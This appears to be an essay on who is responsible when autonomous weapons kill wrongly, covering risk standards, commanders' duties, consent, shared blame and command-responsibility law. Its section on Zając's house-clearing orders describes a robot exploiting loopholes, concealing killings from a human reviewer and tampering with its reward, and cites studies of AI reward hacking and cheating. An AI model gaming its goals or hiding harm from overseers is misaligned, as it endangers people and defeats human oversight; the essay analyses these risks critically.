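Responsibility based on assigned duties still requires some influence, because nobody can have a duty to do what she cannot do. An engineer with no test range and no power to delay delivery cannot have a duty to deliver a tested weapon, but she can have a duty to tell someone who can delay delivery that the weapon is untested. Each person therefore needs enough influence to carry out her own duties, which may be much less than she would need to stop a particular attack.

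### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Engineers can usually tell from one collapse whether a bridge met its standard, but one wrongful killing reveals much less about whether an autonomous weapon met its own. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to Mefloquine, a malaria drug. Suppose the standard is that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate from it. If one patient hallucinates, that case alone does not show whether the drug meets the standard. To find out, somebody has to count the cases among everyone who took it.

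Simpson and Müller imagine a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They do not claim that this rate would be acceptable, but they argue that if it were, and everyone involved had done their duty, nobody would be to blame for the non-combatant's death, because people do not deserve blame for failing to do more than morality requires of them. The victim still had a right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right, which means acting against it permissibly, and *violating* it, which means acting against it wrongly. A person who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right to life. On this view, a careful army whose weapon kills a farmer by mistake also infringes his right to life.

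Someone may still owe the farmer's family compensation, even if no one is to blame. In a similar case, Simpson and Müller hold the company that sells Mefloquine responsible for Andy's hallucinations, because it knows the drug can cause serious harm, and they think it may have to compensate him. But they do not blame the company if the drug does enough good to justify selling it.

Himmelreich showed that a commander controls the risk she creates, but not how large a risk makes her blameworthy. The tolerance level supplies that standard, so she is to blame if she knowingly uses a weapon that does not meet it, or uses a weapon somewhere it was not meant to be used.

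However, counting deaths is a slow way to find out whether a weapon meets its standard. Suppose the authorities allow 1 percent of its attacks to hit non-combatants. Over 100 attacks, a weapon with exactly that rate has about an 8 percent chance of hitting non-combatants in three or more. A weapon with three times that rate has about a 20 percent chance of hitting them in no more than one. An army that relies on the death count could therefore withdraw a weapon that meets the standard, or keep one that doesn't for months.

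Suppose tests show that the true rate is 3 percent instead of 1 percent because an engineer skimped on the sensors. About two-thirds of the deaths are her fault, but nobody can say which ones. She could truthfully tell each family that their relative might have died anyway, but that should not excuse her much. She tripled the danger to everyone the weapon might have hit, and a court could punish her for that without tracing any one death to her.

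### How dangerous a permissible weapon may be

Simpson and Müller consider the objection that only a perfect weapon would be good enough. The objection is that non-combatants never agreed to the risk and seem to gain nothing from it, while the army that sends robots protects its own soldiers by endangering non-combatants. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars and the Rats, Moles and Badgers always walk. Whenever a car hits a pedestrian there, somebody is to blame, usually a Toad.

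They answer that non-combatants in a war zone already face a risk from human soldiers, so they do gain something if robots would put them in less danger than an all-human army would. Similarly, a new dam exposes the villagers below it to the danger that it will collapse, but if they used to face frequent floods, they may now be less likely to drown.

A lower total risk is not enough, because it can hide an unfair distribution. To show this, Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add to it. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among several policies:

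| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of everyone else. Lenman thinks anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. Under policy G, some people gain more than others but nobody loses. Simpson and Müller think good enough robots would be like G, since one side's soldiers would be out of danger and the other side's civilians would be safer. Policy H would be fairer, but robots cannot spread the extra safety evenly.

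They conclude that a permissible weapon must pose less risk to non-combatants than human forces would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Suppose again that infantry patrols wrongly kill someone on 3 percent of their missions and a drone does so on 2 percent. The drone meets the first condition, but if its makers could have reached 1 percent with sensors they already had, it fails the second and nobody should have approved it.

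The comparison with human forces works less well if non-combatants differ in how much danger they face. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which mistakes farm machinery for tanks, might make a valley safer on average but put its farmers in more danger than infantry would. For the farmers, this is policy F. By Lenman's standard, the army would have to protect them in some other way or not use the weapon.

The army might also fight more because robots make fighting cheaper. If it replaces 100 infantry missions with 300 drone sorties, the expected number of wrongful killings rises from three to six, even though each sortie carries a lower risk of one than an infantry mission does. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons could make states too willing to go to war, and they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for using the weapons justly.

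In a footnote, they suggest that the law might demand perfect reliability even where morality does not, because this would give armies and manufacturers a strong incentive to prevent deaths. This reasoning resembles Bentham's, and Hart's reply to Bentham applies here too. The law could fairly make a careful manufacturer pay for every wrongful death, but it could not fairly imprison the manufacturer's engineers.

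### What a commander has to do

Schieman describes the duties of commanders more concretely. His example is the American navy's Captor, an undersea mine of the 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Russian submarine. The navy said that Captor could distinguish submarines from other ships, but every such system makes some mistakes. Commanders therefore had to place it where few civilian ships would pass. They also had to decide whether there was enough hostility to justify sinking a submarine, which they could not learn from an acoustic sensor. Most of a commander's other duties are routine, such as training people, maintaining equipment and noticing who is unfit for duty.

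A commander can fail in these duties without anyone dying. Schieman thinks that the officers who kept Steven Green on duty in Iraq would have been negligent even if Green had never murdered anyone. Schieman also blames some of them for how they treated Justin Watt, the private who risked his life to report the murders. Watt's battalion commander was angry about gaps in the report and said that Watt was lucky not to face charges for making false statements.

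A commander is to blame for a death only if some failure of hers contributed to it. Suppose she skips a required check of her drone's night camera, and the drone kills surrendering soldiers at noon because of an unrelated fault. The army should discipline her for skipping the check, but she is not to blame for the deaths, because the check would not have prevented them.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* likens the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. Under US Navy regulations she is still responsible, and the navy removes her from command. The chapter explains that leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision, which is a fault of their own. But the navy might reasonably remove even a captain who had trained her crew well, because command is a privilege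 and depends on trust. Imprisoning her would require better evidence that she had done something wrong.

The same chapter agrees with Wood that people control very fast weapons by setting their limits beforehand, but it warns that senior leaders may plead that they lacked knowledge and control, and leave operators with the blame. Basing responsibility on assigned duties makes this easier, because senior people assign the duties. An army could write in its manual that the operator must ensure that the drone attacks only lawful targets, but give her half a second to do it. She would fail in her assigned duty whenever the drone made a mistake, but whoever wrote the manual would be at fault.

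### Accepting responsibility in advance

One possible remedy is to hold people to such duties only if they agree to them. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a president, a general or someone of similar rank accept responsibility in advance for everything an army's autonomous weapons do, which they call a "blank check". They accept Sparrow's reasons for ruling out the programmer, the machine and a commander who never agreed to take the blame, but think a commander can fairly assign responsibility to herself.

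Champagne and Tonkens compare their proposal to scapegoating. A scapegoat need not have caused anything, since other people attach the blame to him, much as speakers of a language attach the word "chair" to chairs. They think scapegoating is wrong because the victim is chosen arbitrarily, and that informed consent removes this arbitrariness. In return, the volunteer gets the prestige of high office and the credit for anything the weapons do well. If someone forces her to sign, the person who forced her becomes responsible instead. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons.

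Consent changes what others may do to a person. When a mother guarantees her son's loan, the bank may take her money if he fails to repay it, but she has not defaulted on a loan. If he were sent to prison for fraud, no decent court would let her serve his sentence. A general's signature could similarly commit her to resign, apologise or face the families after a wrongful killing, but it is much harder to see how it could make her *guilty* of the killing. Hart's concern was that people should be able to choose whether to risk punishment, and a volunteer has had that choice. Strawson would ask what her conduct showed about her regard for the victims, and a promise to take the blame shows little about that. It might even show that she took their lives seriously.

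A signature can matter a good deal if the person who signs also decides whether to deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens usually assume that she does. They expect a president who is unsure how the robots will behave to refuse to send them, because she knows she will be punished if they do wrong. She then has real influence over the weapons, and fear of punishment can lead her to restrain them. But her responsibility comes mostly from her power to refuse, since she would be just as much to blame if she launched badly tested robots without signing anything.

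Suppose instead that a defence minister, on taking office, signs a promise to take the blame for launches that colonels decide on and she hears about only afterwards. Unless she can forbid launches or set conditions for them, her fear of punishment protects nobody. The colonels have little to fear because she has agreed to be punished for their mistakes. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that lower-ranking soldiers could also record whether they are willing to accept part of the responsibility. This would help only if they could refuse without ruining their careers.

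They consider the objection that after one volunteer goes to prison, another will sign and the killing will continue. They reply that people learn from disasters, so fewer would be willing to sign each time. This seems plausible if the punishments are severe and well known. But the people who still signed would probably be those least worried about what the weapons might do.

*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who call accepting responsibility a *moral gambit*. They argue that people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know it may do things nobody predicted, so if they go ahead, they accept responsibility for those things too. They must accept it freely and as individuals, not as representatives of an organisation. The army must help them understand what they are accepting by buying weapons whose software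 people can interpret, comparing risks with benefits, auditing its decisions and providing redress for mistakes.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only with non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal one the volunteer would be gambling with other people's lives. This is a serious problem for any argument from consent, because consent covers only what happens to the person who gives it. A patient who agrees to risky surgery risks her own life, but the general also endangers the people in the valley, who have agreed to nothing. Even the permitted gambit puts lives at risk, since a weapon meant to disable trucks can kill a driver. Simpson and Müller's conditions address how large that risk is and what could justify it, which the volunteer's consent cannot settle.

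Chomanski doubts that armies would hold the volunteers to their word. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake but punished no one. A volunteer who expects such leniency risks very little by signing.

If armies did enforce the bargain, Chomanski fears that volunteers would become too cautious. He compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who are blamed more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, an FDA review team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.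 An officer with the same fear of blame might keep a drone on the ground and send infantry who kill more civilians.

The supervisor had plenty of influence, but his fear made him protect himself instead of the patients. An army could reduce this problem by judging how well officers weigh the risks on both sides, and by criticising unjustifiable refusals as well as reckless launches. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* agrees that refusing can be wrong, because a commander who rejects a more precise weapon to keep her conscience clean accepts deaths she could have prevented.

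### Responsibility shared among many people

Champagne and Tonkens look for one person to bear the responsibility, whereas Schulzke thinks armies already divide it through the chain of command, which also limits what people at each level may do. He would put autonomous weapons into this system and hold their creators responsible along with the civilian and military superiors who direct their use. Each person would deserve blame according to what they did, or failed to do, to bring about the wrong.

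Schieman's account differs from this because he does not treat blame as a fixed amount for people to divide, as his view of the Green case shows. People at different levels also decide different things. General Curtis LeMay commanded the firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. Schieman blames him far more than the crews who dropped the bombs, because LeMay was in a position to judge whether the whole campaign did more harm than its purpose could justify and they were not. Schieman asks what difference it would have made if robots had flown the planes. Presumably it would have made very little difference to LeMay's responsibility.

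Miller (2025) offers a theory of how several people can be responsible for one outcome. He imagines an analyst who studies drone footage and reports that a man is burying a bomb, and an operator who relies on her report and kills the man. The analyst would not have reported it unless she expected the operator to act, and the operator would not have fired without her report. They share the aim that the man should die if and only if he is laying a bomb. Miller calls what they do a *joint action*. Each is individually responsible for his or her own part, and each is also responsible, jointly with the other, for the whole of the man's death rather than half of it.

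This works well for a small team, but less well for a programmer who wrote part of the image-recognition software six years earlier. She may have shared the general aim of building a useful weapon but known nothing about this operation. Wrongful deaths are even harder to account for, because nobody on the team aimed at them. Miller answers that politicians and commanders who use a weapon are responsible for its unjust results if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable it was. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. This is sensible, but it depends on negligence, and a negligent person would be at fault even if she didn't belong to a team with a shared aim.

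It is difficult to say whether several small failures can add up to serious blame. Suppose the acceptable limit is for a drone to wrongly kill someone on 1 percent of its sorties, and that the rate would have been 0.7 percent if everyone had done their jobs. Five people each cut a corner, and each raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points, so the actual rate is 1.2 percent. Each can truthfully say in her defence that her lapse alone would have left the drone within the limit, and that the drone would still have exceeded it if she alone had been careful.

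Neither excuse is good. In 1,000 sorties, each lapse will lead to about one more death. Each of the five is to blame for the danger she added, even though her colleagues were careless too. But their faults do not combine into one large fault that belongs to any of them, so none of the five is the right person for an army to punish for the whole excess of 0.2 points.

The right person to hold responsible may be an official whose job was to test the finished drone and who approved it without doing so. She could have stopped it from reaching the army. If no such post exists, the army can create one. Miller argues that institutions can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's roles, because a new role brings new moral duties. The official would be the one identifiable person Champagne and Tonkens want, without being a scapegoat, as long as she has the means to test the drone and the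 authority to reject it.

It seems reasonable for blame to grow with a person's influence, and Miller would punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates, other things being equal. But influence alone is a poor guide to how much blame someone deserves. A minister may have more influence than anyone over which weapons an army buys and still deserve no blame, because she insisted on good tests and acted on the results. Scaling blame by influence would also spread it too widely, since almost everyone in an army slightly affects a drone's error rate. A cook whose bad lunch distracted a technician should not be held even slightly responsible for a killing.

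So blame needs a threshold before it can be scaled. Plausibly, the person must have had a duty to reduce the danger, been able to carry it out and failed to do so. The cook had no such duty. Above the threshold, blame can depend on how much danger the person could have removed and how careless they were. Miller goes further for cases where many people jointly cause a very bad outcome. He thinks a court could hold their whole unit criminally liable, including members who only failed to report what others were doing, even if their individual acts would not normally be crimes. This might encourage people to speak up. But a clerk who did not report a fault should not be held liable if nobody had told him that it mattered.

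The sanctions can differ from person to person. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) suggests that after an unlawful attack, the company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose her chance of promotion, and others might face prosecution or public criticism. In the case of the five people who cut corners, a reprimand or a fine would be enough for a lapse that added 0.1 points, while the official who skipped the final test could lose her job or stand trial.

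To choose a fair arrangement, the article uses a device from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people imagine that they do not know which position they will occupy, so they cannot favour themselves. A person who might turn out to be either a company executive or a young lieutenant would not accept rules that shield executives and leave lieutenants to take the blame. She would probably not excuse the lieutenant completely either, since her own career might depend on what he does. But the article considers only positions within the system that produces and uses the weapons. Someone who might also turn out to be a farmer in the valley would care much more about whether the arrangement prevented deaths. She would still have a reason to oppose punishing the helpless, since she might be helpless herself.

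### Companies that supply AI models

The makers of a weapon may buy part of its software from a company that does not make weapons. Suppose a company sells a general AI model for recognising objects in images, an arms manufacturer adapts it to find targets, and an army uses the resulting weapon. The model misidentifies stretcher-bearers as soldiers carrying a mortar. The supplier did not choose the war or the place where the weapon was used, and it may not have known that its model would go into a weapon.

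The supplier's influence depends largely on how it sold the model. If the model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier may be able to see what customers do with it and cut them off. If the supplier hands over a copy that runs on board the drone, it can do little afterwards except publish warnings. Before the sale, it could have tested the model on pictures of stretcher-bearers, told the manufacturer about the model's weaknesses, forbidden certain uses in the contract or refused to sell. An employee who feared prosecution could have insisted on any of these.

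If blame depended only on a company's influence at the time of the attack, suppliers could avoid it by giving up control as early as possible. Duties prevent this, because a company can have a duty not to hand over a dangerous product carelessly. A supplier that knows about the stretcher-bearers and keeps quiet is at fault even if it can do nothing once the drone is in the air. A supplier that gave a clear warning can defend itself, like Sparrow's careful designers, unless it had reason to think that the customer would ignore the warning.

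*Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) argues that negotiations among the people involved will determine who counts as responsible for military robots. This is probably right as a prediction, and some of these negotiations take place over contracts between suppliers, manufacturers and armies. But a contract can only settle who pays damages, and it can no more settle who is to blame than the minister's signature could. According to Champagne and Tonkens, the American military certifies its equipment as fit for service so that the operator, not the manufacturer, is solely responsible for it. If a supplier hid a fault from the certifiers, the operator has no way of knowing about it, and it would be wrong to let the certificate protect the supplier.

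Some contractors influence a weapon without anyone thinking of them as part of its history. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics. The results indirectly affect which weapons the military buys and how it plans to use them. The simulations contain no civilians, so a weapon that would kill many civilians can look as good as one that would kill none. The consultants may never have had a duty to include civilians, in which case the first person to blame is whoever commissioned the simulations without asking for civilians to be included.

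A court can fine a company, though it cannot imprison one. Champagne and Tonkens point out that a fine works only because it hurts people with an interest in the company, for example by reducing their profits. A supplier can therefore meet something like Zając's sanction criterion if the people who stand to lose money can also change what it sells. An autonomous weapon has no shareholders through whom a fine could influence it.

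## The argument that the weapon itself can be deterred

Armies build autonomous weapons to complete missions. In *Punishing Robots*, Zając argues that the threat of failing a mission could restrain such a weapon much as the threat of prison restrains a soldier. He proposes deterring the machine because he accepts Sparrow's view that neither the designers nor the commander of a truly autonomous weapon has enough control over it to be held responsible for what it does.

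Zając lists four functions of punishment: incapacitating offenders, rehabilitating them, deterring crime, and retribution, which means making offenders suffer for what they did. He thinks an army can achieve all of these except retribution by punishing a machine that feels nothing.

Incapacitation is the easiest, since it only requires switching the machine off or destroying it. Engineers can rehabilitate the machine by reprogramming or retraining it. Zając admits that this may be impossible with some black-box systems, whose inner workings nobody can read, and that the army might have to scrap them.

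These measures work differently on machines than on people. One soldier's crime does not imply that other soldiers would commit it, but a fault in one drone's software is presumably present in every drone that runs it. If 200 copies are still flying, switching off the one that bombed the surrendering soldiers protects hardly anyone. But a correction that works in one drone should work in all of them, whereas reforming one soldier in prison does not reform the others. Either way, somebody has to find the fault and decide to act on it.

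Deterrence is harder to reproduce in a machine, because in humans it relies on fear. Zając replies that fear is just how threats happen to work in humans, and that any machine useful in combat pursues some goal and avoids whatever makes that goal less likely. A commander can therefore discourage the machine from killing civilians by making their deaths count against its success.

### Three orders for clearing a house

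Zając imagines sending a robot into a house that contains both armed fighters and unarmed people. He compares three orders:

- **The ban:** clear the house of fighters without killing anyone unarmed.
- **The allowance:** clear the house without killing more than three unarmed people.
- **The threat:** clear the house, but if any unarmed person dies, the mission has a 90 percent chance of being declared a failure.

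Suppose the robot's only purpose is to obey the ban on killing civilians, and it treats clearing the house after killing a civilian as just as much a failure as not clearing it. It then has no reason to kill a civilian. Zając calls this prevention rather than deterrence, and expects the robot to obey better than any human soldier could. But the ban has no force once the robot has broken it. If a bullet goes through a wall and kills a child, the mission has already failed, and nothing in the order gives the robot a reason to spare anyone else.

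The allowance deters the robot only while further deaths could exceed it. In Zając's example, the house has four rooms with three civilians in each. If the robot kills all three civilians in the first room with grenades, a single accidental death later will ruin the mission, so it has a reason to be careful. But if it clears three rooms without killing a civilian, it can throw grenades into the last room at no risk to the mission. Zając says this would be wanton, because the robot has just shown that it can clear rooms without killing civilians.

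Suppose that the robot succeeds 95 percent of the time when it clears a room carefully and always succeeds when it uses grenades. In the last room, where it has no reason to save grenades, using them would raise its chance of success by five percentage points and kill three people. The order gives no weight to those deaths, so the robot would throw the grenades even if they raised its chance of success by only a tenth of a point.

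Zając's remedy is human supervision. An officer who sees that three rooms are clear can change the order before the robot enters the fourth, provided the link works and there is enough time. Whoever drafts the order could also prevent the problem by telling the robot to choose the method likely to kill the fewest civilians among those that work well enough.

Under the threat, a robot that kills a civilian has at most a 10 percent chance of success, even if it is certain to clear the house. It therefore refrains whenever refraining offers a better chance than that. Suppose it could be certain of clearing the house by shooting through a group of hostages. It would spare them if it had a 60 percent chance of success without shooting them, but it would shoot if that chance were only 5 percent. If shooting them would clear the house only 40 percent of the time, its chance of success after killing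 them would be 4 percent (0.4 × 0.1), so it would spare them even if its chance without shooting were 5 percent.

As Zając words the threat, the penalty is the same for one death as for twelve. After the first death, the robot faces no further penalty for killing, so it will use any method that makes clearing the house more likely. A better order would divide its chance of success by ten for *each* death, reducing it to 10 percent, then 1 percent, then 0.1 percent.

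The threat also works only if someone finds out about the deaths. Zając suggests giving the robot the goal of having a human reviewer declare its mission a success. If the reviewer learns of only half the killings, the chance of failure after a killing falls to 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9), so the robot could kill the hostages and keep a 55 percent chance of success. It could raise that chance by hiding the bodies or leaving a gun beside them.

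In a footnote, Zając mentions a related danger, that the machine might tamper with its own reward, but he does not think it is serious at the level of sophistication he has in mind. Yet he also says that this level is quite high. The robot has to understand complex orders and tell armed people from unarmed ones.

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the danger is serious. AI systems often meet the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that models did this even though they understood what users wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often.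 In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found that models under pressure to reach a target broke ethical, legal or safety limits in 0 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. Rogero (2026) shows in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that asking a model not to cheat often fails. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found that three of five models usually cheated on tasks they could not complete honestly, while two never did. Threatening the models that cheated with shutdown made no difference, but a short note on which requirement took priority stopped all the cheating. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that threats can even backfire. One model always obeyed a firmly worded purchasing rule, but its compliance fell to 34 percent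 when they mentioned a small, unlikely fine. A large and likely fine restored it to 100 percent.

None of these systems was a weapon, and the models differed greatly. Still, Zając's ban requires a machine that both understands its order and is committed to it, and METR's finding shows that a machine can understand an order without being committed to it. Okamoto and colleagues' result suggests that the 90 percent threat could backfire, because a machine that would have obeyed a plain ban might break one with a stated penalty and accept the penalty. However, Zając's penalty is severe, and a severe penalty did work.

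### Whether punishment has to hurt

Sparrow had already considered whether frustrating a robot's desires could punish it. He imagined docking its wages, if it earned any, locking it up, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. He denied that any of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way people found morally compelling. A grieving relative who asked whether the robot had suffered enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears need oil or that it cannot play chess online.

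Sparrow tests whether a robot has really been punished by asking how people would feel if it turned out to be innocent, perhaps because another drone had dropped the bomb. If it had been punished, they would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something in return. But a robot that could be wronged in this way would matter morally as much as a soldier does. Sending it to war in a soldier's place would then defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

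Zając agrees that a robot without feelings cannot suffer retribution, but thinks little is lost. He reads the laws of war as an attempt to limit harm, not to deliver "cosmic justice". For example, they give soldiers on both sides the same rights, even if one side has no good reason to be fighting. He argues that if a weapon reduces the suffering in a war, this clearly outweighs any value that retribution has apart from deterrence. He accepts that most autonomous weapons might not reduce suffering, but concludes that if even one type did when used in one particular way, the impossibility of retribution would be no reason to forbid that use.

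This is a good reply to someone who wants the robot to suffer, but it is less effective against Sparrow's argument about what the relatives of the dead are owed. When an army retrains a drone that killed a woman's husband, it makes other deaths less likely, and that may be the most useful thing it can do. But it would correct a faulty radar for the same reason. Neither retraining the drone nor declaring the mission a failure gives the woman anyone who can answer for her husband's death.

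### Robots that might deserve blame

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023), argues that future robots could fill this role. Human behaviour is too varied for fixed rules, so a robot that works among people will have to learn from their criticism. Cogley calls the internal state that would make it do so *machine guilt*. The robot would register that it had done something wrong and how serious it was, and would change how it judged similar actions in future, but it would not have to feel bad.

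In Cogley's version of the surrender case, the robot bombs the soldiers because enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and then attacked. Officers condemn the bombing, and a robot with machine guilt would presumably give more weight to white flags the next time. Cogley argues that such a robot would deserve blame because blame could serve its usual purpose, which is to mark an act as wrong and get the wrongdoer to admit it. The robot could respond by telling its critics that it was changing its judgments.

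Cogley accepts that punishment, strictly speaking, has to harm someone, and therefore proposes something that resembles punishment, such as disabling the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Cogley thinks it is better if this teaches the robot and reassures everyone else without causing pain, and regards any remaining wish to see the robot hurt as sadistic.

Cogley also objects to Simpson and Müller's approach, which treats autonomous weapons as engineered products with an acceptable rate of error. An army might train a battalion so well that it endangered civilians as little as possible, and less than earlier battalions did. A soldier in that battalion who committed a war crime would still be to blame, however good the battalion's overall record. Cogley thinks a robot that could choose as a soldier does would also be to blame for what it did. The objection is fair if the robot really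 can choose in that way, but Simpson and Müller were mostly thinking of much simpler machines, and Cogley accepts their approach for those.

Machine guilt is probably not enough to make a weapon blameworthy. An email filter adjusts when a user reports that it blocked the wrong message, and a programmer could easily make it apologise, but nobody would think it deserved blame. Cogley's robot does more, because it represents some mistakes as *moral* wrongs. But it might have learned only that its officers disapprove of bombing people who wave white flags, without understanding why anyone should object, in which case it would be no more to blame than Campbell's chop-stealing dog.

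People may blame robots anyway. Cogley cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that players had lost a game. About 65 percent of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. Cogley uses this to answer the philosopher John Danaher's fear that people seeking retribution will not think robots deserve it and will unfairly punish programmers or manufacturers instead.

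The experiment shows how people feel about robots but doesn't establish what robots deserve. It also suggests that armies might avoid scrutiny by destroying a drone in public. If that satisfied the families, fewer people might ask who had sent the drone out untested. Cogley says that programmers and commanders who acted wrongly should be punished too, but this will happen only if someone still wants to investigate them.

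### The people who write the orders

Zając's substitute for deterrence works only if commanders can "set and reset tasks" for the machine and are "genuinely in command of the system". Such a commander can choose between the ban and the allowance, and fear of a court martial could lead her to choose the ban. If the ban works as well as he claims, her choice would protect every civilian in the house. She would then meet the sanction criterion, although he concedes at the start that commanders of truly autonomous weapons have too little control to be responsible. If orders do not restrain the machine, his concession stands but his solution fails, because the threat of failure is part of the machine's orders.

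Zając might compare the commander to a legislator, who deters murder by setting a penalty and is not held responsible for the murders that still occur. But a commander sends the robot to a particular place and sets its goals there, and a legislator does neither with a murderer. A murderer can also be held responsible for what he does, which is true of a robot only if Cogley is right.

Zając probably conceded more to Sparrow than he had to. The sanction criterion requires only that a commander's orders restrain the machine, not that they determine what it does, and an order that makes a civilian's death very unlikely restrains it considerably. The commander can fairly be held responsible for the order she chose and for the risk that remained. If the machine kills someone contrary to the best order anyone could have written, she is not to blame for the killing itself.

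Zając comes close to saying this in another footnote. The laws of war forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and he writes that the people who drafted the machine's rules of engagement would be to blame for such attacks. Suppose an army uses the allowance of three civilian deaths for a house where the only fighter is a lookout with an old rifle. If the robot kills three civilians there, it has obeyed its order, and the fault lies in the allowance, which a person chose.

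Drafters might say they did not foresee what the robot would do in the last room. Writing a goal without loopholes is hard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cautions against blaming the people who write goals for AI systems, because experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most goals. It recommends testing each new goal repeatedly and still distrusting it afterward. With a weapon, though, this is a reason to expect more of the drafters. If they know that most orders have loopholes, they have a duty to look for them before the robot enters a house with people in it.

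Responsibility for the three deaths in Zając's last room therefore depends on who could have changed the order. If a supervisor watched the robot clear three rooms and had time to cancel its permission to throw grenades, fear of a court martial could have made her do so. If the enemy had jammed her link, only the drafter could have prevented the deaths, by writing a better order beforehand. If the order already clearly banned grenades and the robot threw them anyway, investigators should ask whether anyone had tested how reliably it obeyed.

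## How much control the law requires

Suppose an officer knew that Zając's robot sometimes ignored a ban on grenades and sent it into the house anyway. A prosecutor could charge her as a commander who failed to restrain a subordinate, or as a killer who used the robot as her weapon. A court could convict her as a commander only if it found that she had a good deal of control over whoever did the killing. Convicting her as the killer would require less evidence of control but much more evidence of what she knew and intended.

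### Commanders and subordinates

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander is guilty if subordinates under her *effective control* committed war crimes, she knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or punish the offenders. She need not have ordered the crimes or wanted them to happen.

The leading case on effective control concerns a prison camp at Čelebići in Bosnia, where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serbs in 1992. Guards killed, tortured and raped prisoners. Zejnil Delalić had coordinated the local war effort and later led a tactical group of the Bosnian army. The United Nations tribunal for crimes in the Yugoslav wars acquitted him because he did not have enough command over the camp and its guards. According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, prosecutors argued on appeal that influence over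 the guards should suffice.

The appeal judges rejected this argument in February 2001. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, from the court that took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces the key passage. Effective control is the material ability to prevent subordinates from committing crimes or to punish them if they do. The judges did not require a commander to exercise this control in any particular way, but they found too little support in state practice and earlier rulings for accepting "substantial influence" instead.

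The tribunal soon applied this test to Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician. Its trial judges, quoted by Case Matrix Network, found that he had "tremendous influence and power" in central Bosnia and sometimes issued orders, but that he was outside the formal command structure and lacked effective control. They still convicted him for planning, instigating and ordering crimes, so a person can be guilty for how he uses his influence even when it falls short of effective control.

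Rank alone does not prove effective control. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* explains that a commander's legal authority is a reasonable basis for assuming she had effective control, but prosecutors must still prove it beyond reasonable doubt. An army manual that puts a lieutenant in charge is therefore not enough to make her guilty as a commander.

Because of the word "or" in the definition, a commander who learns of a massacre the next morning, too late to prevent it, still had effective control if the killers were under her command and she can have them tried. Zając's sanction criterion would excuse her for the massacre, since fear of prison could not have led her to stop it. The legal doctrine does not excuse her if she then does nothing, although it seems more accurate to blame her for letting the killers go unpunished than for the killings.

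In another judgment from the Yugoslavia tribunal in the Case Matrix Network collection, the judges held that a superior does not escape responsibility just because other superiors are responsible too. So if two commanders could each have grounded a unit, neither is excused just because the other is also responsible.

### What a distant commander can do

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out its own version of command responsibility in Article 28. A military commander is guilty if forces under her effective control commit crimes because she failed to control them properly, provided that she knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within her power. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who must have known of the crimes or consciously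 ignored information that clearly indicated them.

How much a commander must do depends on how much control she has. Another UN tribunal tried Théoneste Bagosora, a Rwandan colonel, over the 1994 genocide. Its appeal judges held that the necessary and reasonable measures depended on his degree of effective control over his subordinates. They also held that a crisis does not relieve a commander of his duty, as the extract in the Case Matrix Network collection shows.

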